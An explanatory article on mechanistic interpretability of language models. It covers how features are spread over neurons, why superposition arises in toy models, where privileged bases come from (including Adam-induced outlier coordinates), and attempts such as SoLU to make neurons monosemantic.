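# How features map onto neurons in language models, and the case for overcomplete dictionaries

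## What does it mean for a feature to be spread over many neurons?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, and to understand how the model works, researchers in mechanistic interpretability have to find out which numbers carry which information. This would be easiest if every neuron, the smallest unit of the network, stood for one recognisable thing, such as French or computer code. Some neurons come close, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports that they seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), by much of the same group, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the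 messages by which a browser fetches a web page) and Korean text. A single property of the text can also show up in the values of many neurons at once.

### Where the neurons are

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer typically has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is a running sum of the earlier blocks' contributions, called the residual stream.

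An MLP block starts by multiplying the residual-stream vector by a matrix of weights, the up-projection, which usually gives a longer vector. It then applies an activation function to every number in that longer vector separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers that come out are the values of the neurons. A second matrix, the down-projection, mixes them into a vector of the residual stream's length, and the block adds this vector to the stream. Leaving out normalisation, and writing r for the residual-stream vector:

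x = ReLU(W_up r + c_up)

MLP output = W_down x + c_down

A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP activation vector x, and the set of all possible activation vectors is the activation space. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, so each token of each text gives one point in a 512-dimensional space. The vector x comes before the down-projection and the MLP output comes after it, while the residual stream mixes the outputs of many blocks. One can search for features in any of these, but only the coordinates of x are neurons.

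### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". They usually assume that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector shifts along that direction when the property is present and shifts further when it is more strongly present.

Some of the evidence predates transformers. Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic works on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear when its features correspond to directions. They caution that a feature itself is almost certainly a complicated, nonlinear function of the text, and that only the last step, from the values of the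 features to the activation vector, is a weighted sum. One reason they give to expect linear representations is that the next layer begins by multiplying by a matrix, so a neuron there can pick out a direction in one step, which it could not do with a nonlinear code.

Bricken and colleagues write the assumption as a decomposition:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector for one token, and b is a vector that is the same for every input. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a unit vector with one entry per neuron. The number fᵢ is the activation of feature i on this token. In their method it is never negative, and it should be zero for most features on most tokens. The sign ≈ means that the sum only approximates x. A feature is spread over many neurons if its dᵢ has many entries well away from zero.

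The formula is a familiar kind of matrix factorisation. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) disputes that every feature fits it.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the notation suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", when it looks much more like a mixture of two. The second requires that people understand the property, which would exclude, for example, a chemical regularity that the protein-folding system AlphaFold had found but no chemist yet understood. The third, which they used, counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular and advise against settling on any definition early. Nobody can check the third definition on the model at hand, because the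 larger network it refers to usually doesn't exist. It is also a little odd that it defines features by whether they would get their own neuron, since the research programme later moved away from neurons.

### Two neurons, three features

For example, a layer of two neurons could represent three features: French text with direction (1, 0), computer code with direction (0, 1), and DNA sequences with direction (0.6, 0.8). All three directions have length one, and b is zero.

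| | French | code | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The DNA column shows one feature spread over two neurons. When DNA is active at strength 1, neuron 1 has an activation of 0.6 and neuron 2 has an activation of 0.8. The top row shows that neuron 1 also responds to a second feature. Someone who collected the texts that activate neuron 1 would find both French prose and strings of A, C, G and T, and might search in vain for what they have in common.

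A feature can use a single neuron without that neuron being a reliable sign of the feature. French uses only neuron 1, but DNA uses neuron 1 too, which makes the neuron polysemantic (it responds to unrelated kinds of input).

If neuron 1 has an activation of 0.6, the cause could be weak French or full-strength DNA. Neuron 2 distinguishes the two cases, because its activation is 0 for French and 0.8 for DNA. But even both neurons together can be ambiguous. French at 0.6 together with code at 0.8 gives (0.6, 0.8), the same activations as DNA at strength 1. The geometry alone doesn't determine which features are active, so the usual choice is the solution with the fewest active features, here DNA alone. This works well if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. It would give the wrong answer for a program with comments in French, where French and code are both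 active.

The same numbers show interference, the false signal that one active feature causes in the reading of another. A simple way to read a feature from the activation vector is to take the dot product, which means multiplying the vector by the feature's direction entry by entry and adding up the results. With only DNA active at strength 1, the reading for French is 0.6 and the reading for code is 0.8, although the text contains neither.

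In a real layer the table is much bigger. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely would fill 512 rows and 4,096 columns. A space with 512 axes has only 1,024 directions that use a single neuron, a positive and a negative one for each. If all 4,096 columns differ, at least 3,072 of them must therefore involve two or more neurons, and the average row must have at least 14 nonzero entries. But this count treats every nonzero entry alike, so a column with 0.99 on one neuron and 0.14 on another counts as a spread-out feature, even though most people would say it more or less has its own neuron.

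### Aligned, rotated, overcomplete

From the point of view of a single neuron, quite different arrangements can look the same.

Features are aligned with the neurons when each feature's direction lies along a neuron's axis and no two features share an axis. A layer that represented French and code but not DNA would be an example. When features are aligned this way, each neuron has one meaning, so a dictionary is unnecessary.

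If the two directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), in a layer that allows negative values, both neurons respond to both features. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost, because rotating the axes back restores the original code. The neurons are polysemantic only because of the coordinates used to read the layer. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so such a rotation has no disadvantage there. In an MLP, the activation function acts on each axis separately, which somewhat favors features that line up with the neurons.

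When we include DNA again, there are three features but only two neurons, so no choice of axes gives each feature its own axis. A set of directions that outnumbers the dimensions is called an overcomplete dictionary. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that cannot all be at right angles. It is the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons.

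Definitions of superposition disagree about some cases. If we drop the code feature and keep French at (1, 0) and DNA at (0.6, 0.8), two neurons represent two features along directions that aren't perpendicular. We can still recover both values exactly, since DNA is x₂/0.8 and French is x₁ − 0.75x₂. By the formal criterion of Elhage and colleagues, this is not superposition, because the two directions are linearly independent. It is superposition by the definition Shi and colleagues take from Prieto and colleagues, which requires overlapping directions and recoverable values. Most discussion concerns layers with more features than dimensions, which both groups would call superposition as long as the values can still be recovered.

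A layer can have polysemantic neurons because it has more features than neurons, or because its feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. If the features are only rotated, 512 well-chosen directions would be enough to describe a layer of 512 neurons. The Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists two more ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition, one of which is nonlinear representations. Finding many polysemantic neurons therefore supports the claim that neurons are the wrong unit, but not the further claim that the right unit is an overcomplete dictionary.

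### From distributed codes to dictionaries

The idea is about forty years old. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a scheme with one computing element per entity a local representation. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many entities. These two properties correspond to the column and the row of the table above. Distributed representations attracted them because they help a network generalise. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from all the units in the chimpanzee pattern change. Gorillas have a similar pattern, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. They already called the harmful version of this effect, between unrelated items, interference, and noted that orthogonal patterns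 would eliminate both this interference and the useful generalisation. Smolensky's chapter "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" appeared in the second volume of the same collection, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986).

In a 1984 report on distributed representations, quoted in the forum thread *Distributed Representations (1984) by Hinton*, Hinton lists choosing a pattern for each item as one of the hard problems. In a language model, training determines these patterns, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they are.

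"Distributed" has more than one meaning. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) uses an example that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe published in 1989, in which a few neurons that are either on or off encode coloured shapes. One code gives every combination of colour and shape its own neuron. Another has separate neurons for colours and for shapes, so a green square switches on two of them. The green square could then be one feature spread over two neurons or two features with a neuron each, depending on what counts as a feature, and nobody has settled that definition. Olah takes the second view and calls this composition. He distinguishes it from superposition, in which unrelated items share neurons because there are too few for each item to have its own. Even a good measurement doesn't settle this. In the code with one neuron per combination, a linear probe (a weighted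 sum of neurons fitted to detect a property) would easily detect "red", but Olah still thinks it wrong to say that the code has a red feature.

Interpretability researchers came to the problem through image models, where Olah and colleagues drew attention to polysemantic neurons in 2020. The usual example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed several ways to deal with superposition, including training models without it and using dictionary learning to find the directions in models that have it. Dictionary learning soon became the main approach. The favoured method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active units. *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, traces it to a 2022 interim report by Sharkey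 and two 2023 papers, one by Cunningham and Sharkey and the other *Towards Monosemanticity*.

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They took no side on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought it significant that similar features turned up in different models.

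## Why would a network make its features share neurons?

A dictionary with more directions than neurons is only worth looking for if the model represents more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do this when features are rare, because it lowers their training error.

### A network with known features

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. An input to their toy model is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance, independently of the others. The network compresses the list into d numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

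h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the feature values, h is the activation vector, and column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every feature's direction. This is the simple reading that made French and code seem present in pure DNA text. The bias b adds a constant to each dot product before the ReLU.

Training minimises the squared error, summed over features and averaged over inputs:

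L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ is a number the researchers choose to say how much errors on feature i matter.

In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the other fifteen. When features were active less often, it stored more than five. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions.

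The coordinates of h aren't strictly neurons, because no activation function acts on them. The toy model explains why features share dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and made the features sparse, the features shared neurons too.

### Why a linear model never gains

If we leave out the ReLU and assume independent features with mean zero and variance one, the loss splits into two parts:

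L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ Iᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network gives more features a direction of length one. Elhage and colleagues call this feature benefit. The right-hand sum is interference, which grows when directions overlap.

In a linear model, sharing neurons can at best match the error from dropping the extra features, however rare the features are. The interference cancels out any gain from storing more features. To rebuild all n features, WᵀW would have to be the identity matrix, but its rank is at most d because everything passes through d numbers. If the features are equally important, the best matrix of that rank still leaves an error equal to the variance of n − d features. The network could get the same error by storing d features perfectly and guessing the average for the rest.

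The ReLU makes sharing neurons worthwhile by removing some of the interference between features. If only one feature is active and its direction has a negative dot product with another feature's, the false reading for the other feature is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive false readings, but it shrinks the true ones.

### Two features, one dimension

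The smallest case, which can be worked out by hand, has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, and when it is active, its value is uniform on [0, 1].

The network could set W = [1, 0], which stores feature 1 perfectly, and always output the mean of feature 2, which is p/2. The loss is then the variance of feature 2. The mean of its square is p/3 and the square of its mean is p²/4, so the loss is p/3 − p²/4.

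The network could instead set W = [1, −1] with no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only feature 1 is active, h = x₁ and the outputs are x₁ and 0, which is correct. If only feature 2 is active, h = −x₂ and the outputs are 0 and x₂, which is also correct. Errors occur only when both are active. The output for the larger value is then the difference between the two values, and the output for the smaller is zero, so each is too low by the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the two errors add up to a loss of 2 × p²/6 = p²/3.

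| p | Store one, guess the other | Store both as [1, −1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 |
| 0.8 | 0.1067 | 0.2133 |

Sharing a neuron gives a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever p is below 4/7. The loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to how often it occurs, while the loss from sharing depends on how often two features occur together, which is far less often when features are rare.

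The value 4/7 is specific to this set-up. Shi and colleagues work through the same example with features that are either 0 or 1. Sharing is then better below p = 1/2 if the network outputs zero for the dropped feature, but only below p = 1/3 if it outputs the mean. They also show that the best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance at any p, while the fraction explained by the ReLU readout approaches 1 as p falls. A linear probe could therefore score badly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

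Three features fit into two dimensions in much the same way, with directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, it can be recovered exactly because its false readings on the other two are negative. But if all three are active at equal strength, their directions add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

### Ignored, shared or dedicated

Suppose the second feature has importance I while the first keeps importance 1. By the same arithmetic, sharing beats ignoring the second feature when I is above 2p/(4 − 5p), and beats ignoring the first when I is below (4 − 5p)/(2p). At p = 0.05, sharing is best for any I between about 0.027 and 37.5. At p = 0.5 the range is only about 0.67 to 1.5, and at p = 4/7 it shrinks to the single point I = 1.

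At the edge of the range, the best weights jump from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with physics, and found such jumps in both the calculated losses and trained networks.

But the list of candidate weights was incomplete. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, solved the two-feature model exactly without the bias term. When both features are important and often active, he found another solution, in which each feature has a weight of about 0.71. The network then stores something like the average of the two features and cannot distinguish them. He also found that some transitions are smooth.

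In larger networks a feature can have other fractions of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. In an antipodal pair, where the directions are exact opposites, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. With three directions 120 degrees apart, each has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. In the earlier example with French, code and DNA, the values are about 0.74, 0.61 and 0.50. They add up to 1.85, although two dimensions were available, so that arrangement is a little wasteful.

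Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Each feature took up a fraction of a dimension, and these fractions clustered around particular values, such as 1/2 for features in pairs and 2/5 for features in regular pentagons. The features formed pairs over a wide range of sparsity. The researchers suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model.

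Which features share neurons depends on which occur together. The toy models tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together and, when there was room, gave perpendicular directions to features that always did. If language models behave similarly, features for Korean text and HTTP requests would be good candidates to share neurons, because the two seldom appear in the same passage.

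### How many directions fit

Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to one, so each squared coordinate of a random unit vector averages 1/d. If we rotate the axes so that a second unit vector lies along one of them, the dot product of the two vectors is the first vector's coordinate along that axis. Two random directions therefore have a cosine of order 1/√d, or about 0.04 for 512 dimensions.

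The chance that the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions exceeds a tolerance ε in absolute value is at most 2exp(−dε²/2), so about exp(dε²/4) directions can coexist with no pair over the tolerance. For 512 dimensions and ε = 0.3, that is about 100,000 directions. With ε = 0.1, however, the formula guarantees fewer than the 512 directions that can fit at right angles.

Even if the interference between each pair of features is small, it adds up when many features are active. If k features are active and their false contributions have random signs, they partly cancel, and the total is of order √(k/d). If they all have the same sign, the total can reach k/√d. So the network should tolerate a number of active features not far below d on a typical input, but only about √d in the worst case.

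*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves results of this kind for the toy model with features that are either on or off. The output only has to be positive for exactly the active features. With n features in d dimensions and well-spread directions, a random input meets this requirement with high probability for up to about d/log n active features. Every possible input meets it for up to about √d. In one example, 50 directions share 25 dimensions, and every pair overlaps by 1/7 in size. The theorem guarantees that any 3 active features can be identified, and the paper also gives an input with 6 active features for which the output is correct.

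These results describe growth rates, and their constants are restrictive. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with the smallest overlaps that geometry allows, the theorem for random inputs guarantees success 95% of the time only if about two features are active on average. The true limit could be much higher, since the theorem gives a sufficient condition, but d/log n is not a reliable forecast for a real layer.

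How many features a layer can hold also depends on how they are read. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k², while an algorithm that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width proportional to k times a logarithm. The next layer of a network applies a matrix and a simple nonlinearity, for which no comparable general bound exists. A researcher with a good search algorithm might therefore recover features that the network itself cannot read.

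*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a network as dividing its d dimensions among its features, so the features' shares add up to at most d. In its toy model, which has a quadratic output instead of a ReLU, features of middling importance get a fraction of a dimension only if their values are more heavy-tailed than a Gaussian, meaning a kurtosis above 3. A feature that is active with probability p and then uniform on [−1, 1] has a kurtosis of 1.8/p, so in this model it is sparse enough to share a dimension when p is below 0.6.

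There is some indirect evidence that larger models work like this. In a model of width d, the squared overlap of random directions averages 1/d, so if interference dominates the loss, doubling the width should halve it. Liu and colleagues found that the loss of open-weight language models scales as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis treats tokens as the features and examines the model's final output matrix, so it provides little evidence about the intermediate layers.

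### Computing with shared neurons

An MLP block has to calculate new features, for instance one that is active when two others are. Calculating a feature's absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can do this for only 20 features. Elhage and colleagues found that 40 neurons could learn to approximate the absolute values of many more features if the features were sparse. They conjectured that real networks noisily simulate much larger networks.

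Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that does this for logical ANDs. As Shi and colleagues describe the design, each ReLU neuron receives a random subset of the on-off inputs and has a bias of −1, so it activates only when at least two of its inputs are on. The average activation of the neurons connected to both inputs A and B indicates whether both are on. Other pairs sometimes activate these neurons too, but the average is accurate if few inputs are on at once. Each AND is therefore spread over many neurons, which also help compute many other ANDs.

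The number of neurons this takes grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, but for a million inputs that power is about 25 billion.

The number of features a layer can compute is also limited. Adler and Shavit (2024) considered a general-purpose network whose weights specify which ANDs it computes and in what order. Specifying an order for N outputs takes about N log N bits, and a layer of width d has about d² weights of a few bits each. So d² must be at least of order N log N, and the network can compute at most about d²/log d features, although the number it could store is exponential in d. This limit applies to a network that must be able to perform any task in the family, so a layer specialised for one convenient task could do better.

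None of this guarantees that training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which they took as evidence of computation with shared neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features into one another's targets, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. On the clean task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that a network trained with squared error handles half the features and ignores the rest. The network shared neurons only when they penalised large errors more heavily. When the loss used the fourth power of the error, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron was used by 10 to 12 features.

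This complicates the account from the 2022 toy model, where squared error was enough to make features share neurons. It suggests that the pressure to share is weaker for computing than for storing, although Shi and colleagues warn against generalising from one task.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Features can share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Before training, the weights are random, so a neuron may happen to respond slightly more than the others to two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both connections. According to Shi and colleagues, this happens only if something pushes each feature towards few neurons, such as a penalty on activations or certain kinds of noise.

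Features could often end up sharing neurons by accident. If 512 features each landed on one of 512 neurons at random, about 135 neurons would get two or more features and about 188 would get none. With 1,024 neurons, about 92 would still be shared. Real training doesn't place features purely at random, and it can separate features that interfere with each other, but the starting point still matters. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting with a negative bias produced more neurons with a single meaning without increasing the loss, even when there were fewer neurons than features.

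Redundancy is another cause. Some networks train with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. A feature that relies on one neuron vanishes whenever that neuron is off, so spreading each feature over several neurons is safer, and the spread-out features overlap. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, credit this explanation to Marshall and Kirchner. In their own experiments, Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features per neuron from how evenly activation is distributed over the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and found that dropout lowered this estimate. If both results hold, dropout can make neurons more polysemantic while the layer represents fewer features.

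Features at right angles to one another can also share neurons if they are rotated relative to the neuron axes. Some neurons only look polysemantic. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may just be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) used words with several senses to test neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons, the two inputs shared a word form.

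Any of these causes could produce the same polysemantic neurons as superposition, so lists of what individual neurons respond to cannot show that superposition is present. That requires evidence that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. Researchers can easily count the features in the toy models because they chose them. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from each cause.

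## When do features line up with single neurons, and can training force it?

Superposition explains why features might have to share neurons, but not why some features have a neuron to themselves. That can only happen regularly if a neuron's axis differs in some way from the other directions in activation space. When the architecture makes a set of axes special, Elhage and colleagues call those axes a privileged basis, and they typically use the word "neuron" only for the axes of such a basis.

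### Which axes are special

Suppose we rotate the residual-stream vector r, so that the stream carries Rr instead, where R is a rotation matrix. We replace every matrix that reads from the stream, such as W_up, with W_up Rᵀ, and every matrix that writes to it, such as W_down, with R W_down. The inputs to the neurons are W_up Rᵀ R r = W_up r, as before. If we set normalisation aside, the new model gives the same output for every text, although the coordinates of its residual stream have changed. So the original axes had no special meaning. The compression model of the previous section can be rotated in the same way, since replacing W with RW leaves WᵀW unchanged.

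An activation function takes this freedom away. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). With ReLU we can still reorder the neurons, or multiply each by a positive number, and adjust the weights to match, but neither change mixes two neurons.

The MLP activations therefore have a privileged basis, unlike the residual stream. The MLP output also lacks one, even though only one matrix separates it from the neurons, because no function acts on its coordinates separately before it joins the stream. This matters in practice because circuits built from MLP activations turn out to be much smaller than those built from MLP outputs.

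A privileged basis gives features a reason to line up with it, but the pressure to share neurons can be stronger.

### Special axes in the residual stream

Trained models don't quite follow this theory. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would point in a random direction and put only about 1/√d of its strength on each of the d coordinates, or about 3% for d = 1,280.

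Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes had absolute values above 6, their threshold for an outlier. They also used a test that needs no threshold, the kurtosis of the coordinates for one token. If the axes are arbitrary, this should be about 3, because the coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, look like independent draws from a Gaussian. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

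They then ruled out two explanations. The first was LayerNorm, the normalisation step in their transformer, which treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. The outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. The second was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Rotating a trained model's weights changed its loss by less than the loss varies between training runs with different random seeds. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks, and these performed as well as the original. When all blocks shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates in which the blocks compute but not in the stream itself. When each block had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared.

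That left Adam, the rule that most language models use to turn gradients into weight updates. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. If the first gradient is (3, 4), the first step is roughly proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is a different direction in the original space. Plain gradient descent would step in the same direction in both cases. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah only tentatively concluded that Adam was the cause, because they had reached it by ruling out other explanations.

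Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is presumably why large models aren't trained with it.

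Later work on optimizers supports this. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing their statistics, and reports that this practically eliminates the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) finds that two common optimizers produce fewer outliers when modified to work in a rotated parameter space. One of the rotated versions, SOAP, also learns slightly faster per step, so the outliers don't seem to be necessary for fast training.

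These experiments explain why some axes of the residual stream are unusual, but they don't show that those axes mean anything. Even 60 outlier coordinates are less than 5% of the 1,280 total. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with the outliers, but they don't present it.

### Toy neurons with one meaning or several

Elhage and colleagues studied features in a layer with real neurons by applying a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, so that h = ReLU(Wx). The model had ten features and five neurons, with each feature 25% less important than the one before. Small networks like this often get stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss.

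When features were active often, the neurons were monosemantic, meaning each represented one feature. As features became rarer, each neuron represented a few features, and then more. Some networks had neurons of both kinds. Even when features shared neurons, each feature typically used a particular set of them.

This model's weakness is that its task doesn't require a ReLU. The network only has to copy its input, and training tends to bypass the ReLU where possible. If the network has a bias, for example, it learns to shift all the neurons into the positive range, where the ReLU has no effect and so no longer favors aligning features with single neurons.

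The researchers therefore switched to the absolute-value task, which does need a ReLU:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Each input is usually zero and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. Two neurons per feature can compute the absolute value exactly, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. In the network with 40 neurons and 100 features, each neuron represented a single feature when features were dense. Features shared neurons only once they became sparse enough.

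At intermediate sparsity, many neurons represented one feature while others were highly polysemantic, and the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many neurons also had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. For example, suppose a neuron has weight 1 on its primary feature and 0.3 on a secondary one, and both features range up to 1. Any activation above 0.3 must then involve the primary feature. A researcher who looks only at the texts that activate this neuron most strongly will think it has one meaning, because the secondary feature alone produces only weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues note that people had already seen this in language models, where many neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations but respond to other things at weaker ones.

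Unequal weights can also help the network control interference. In one solution, a neuron had input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, with output weights of ½ and 2. If A alone is active at strength 1, the neuron's activation is 2. The output for A is correctly 1, but the output for B is 4 instead of 0. If B alone is active at strength −1, the activation is ½, the output for B is correctly 1, and the false output for A is only ¼. With equal weights, each feature would cause a false output of 1 for the other. The unequal weights therefore reduce the false output for A but increase the one for B. A second neuron corrects the error in B by pushing its output below zero whenever A would have triggered it, and the final ReLU turns the negative number into 0. It would be hard to guess the second neuron's purpose by looking at that neuron alone.

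In the toy models, a penalty on the size of the hidden activations easily forces features to line up with neurons. The penalty removes superposition, but the loss goes up because the network drops its less important features. Researchers have tried to improve on this tradeoff in language models.

### SoLU

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of a language model so that the neurons in a layer compete:

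SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one, and gives most of the total to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's fraction. An input of (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0), so the large values suppress the small ones.

SoLU also shrinks a feature spread over many neurons more than a feature with its own neuron. For example, the inputs (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, but SoLU turns the first into a vector of length 1.4 and the second into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which has length ½.

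With this change alone, the neurons seemed much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as standard models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU recovered the lost performance. In blinded comparisons, people could then quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of neurons, up from 35% in standard models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

The LayerNorm probably also allowed superposition to return. LayerNorm rescales its input to a standard size, so multiplying the whole vector by a positive constant beforehand doesn't change the output. When a token's features are all spread across many neurons, SoLU shrinks the vector and LayerNorm enlarges it again. The researchers were reading the neurons before the LayerNorm, where such features look negligible, while the rest of the network received them at a normal size. They reported theoretical and experimental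 evidence that features were hidden this way, and warned that SoLU might make some features easier to interpret by making others harder. The forum essay *Interpretability isn't free* takes the result as a hint that the core of the problem can't be solved.

That seems too pessimistic a conclusion to draw from one activation function. But the 60% is a share of neurons, not of the information in the layer, and a hypothesis someone finds quickly could easily describe only a neuron's primary feature.

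### One active neuron at a time

Bricken and colleagues trained models with one-hot activations, so only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, because superposition needs combinations of neurons, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained why with a small example. In it, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the data has four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, all four are equally common, and each determines a different next token. Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

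Suppose the neuron is on only for A. When A is present, the model predicts its token with certainty and the loss is 0. In the other three quarters of cases, it spreads its prediction over three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. A polysemantic neuron that is on for both A and B does better, because the model always has two candidates left and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

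The loss in this example is ln 4 minus the entropy of the neuron's on-off signal, so it is lowest when the entropy is highest, which happens when the neuron is on half the time. With 1,000 equally common features, the best single neuron would be on for 500 of them, and it wouldn't matter which 500.

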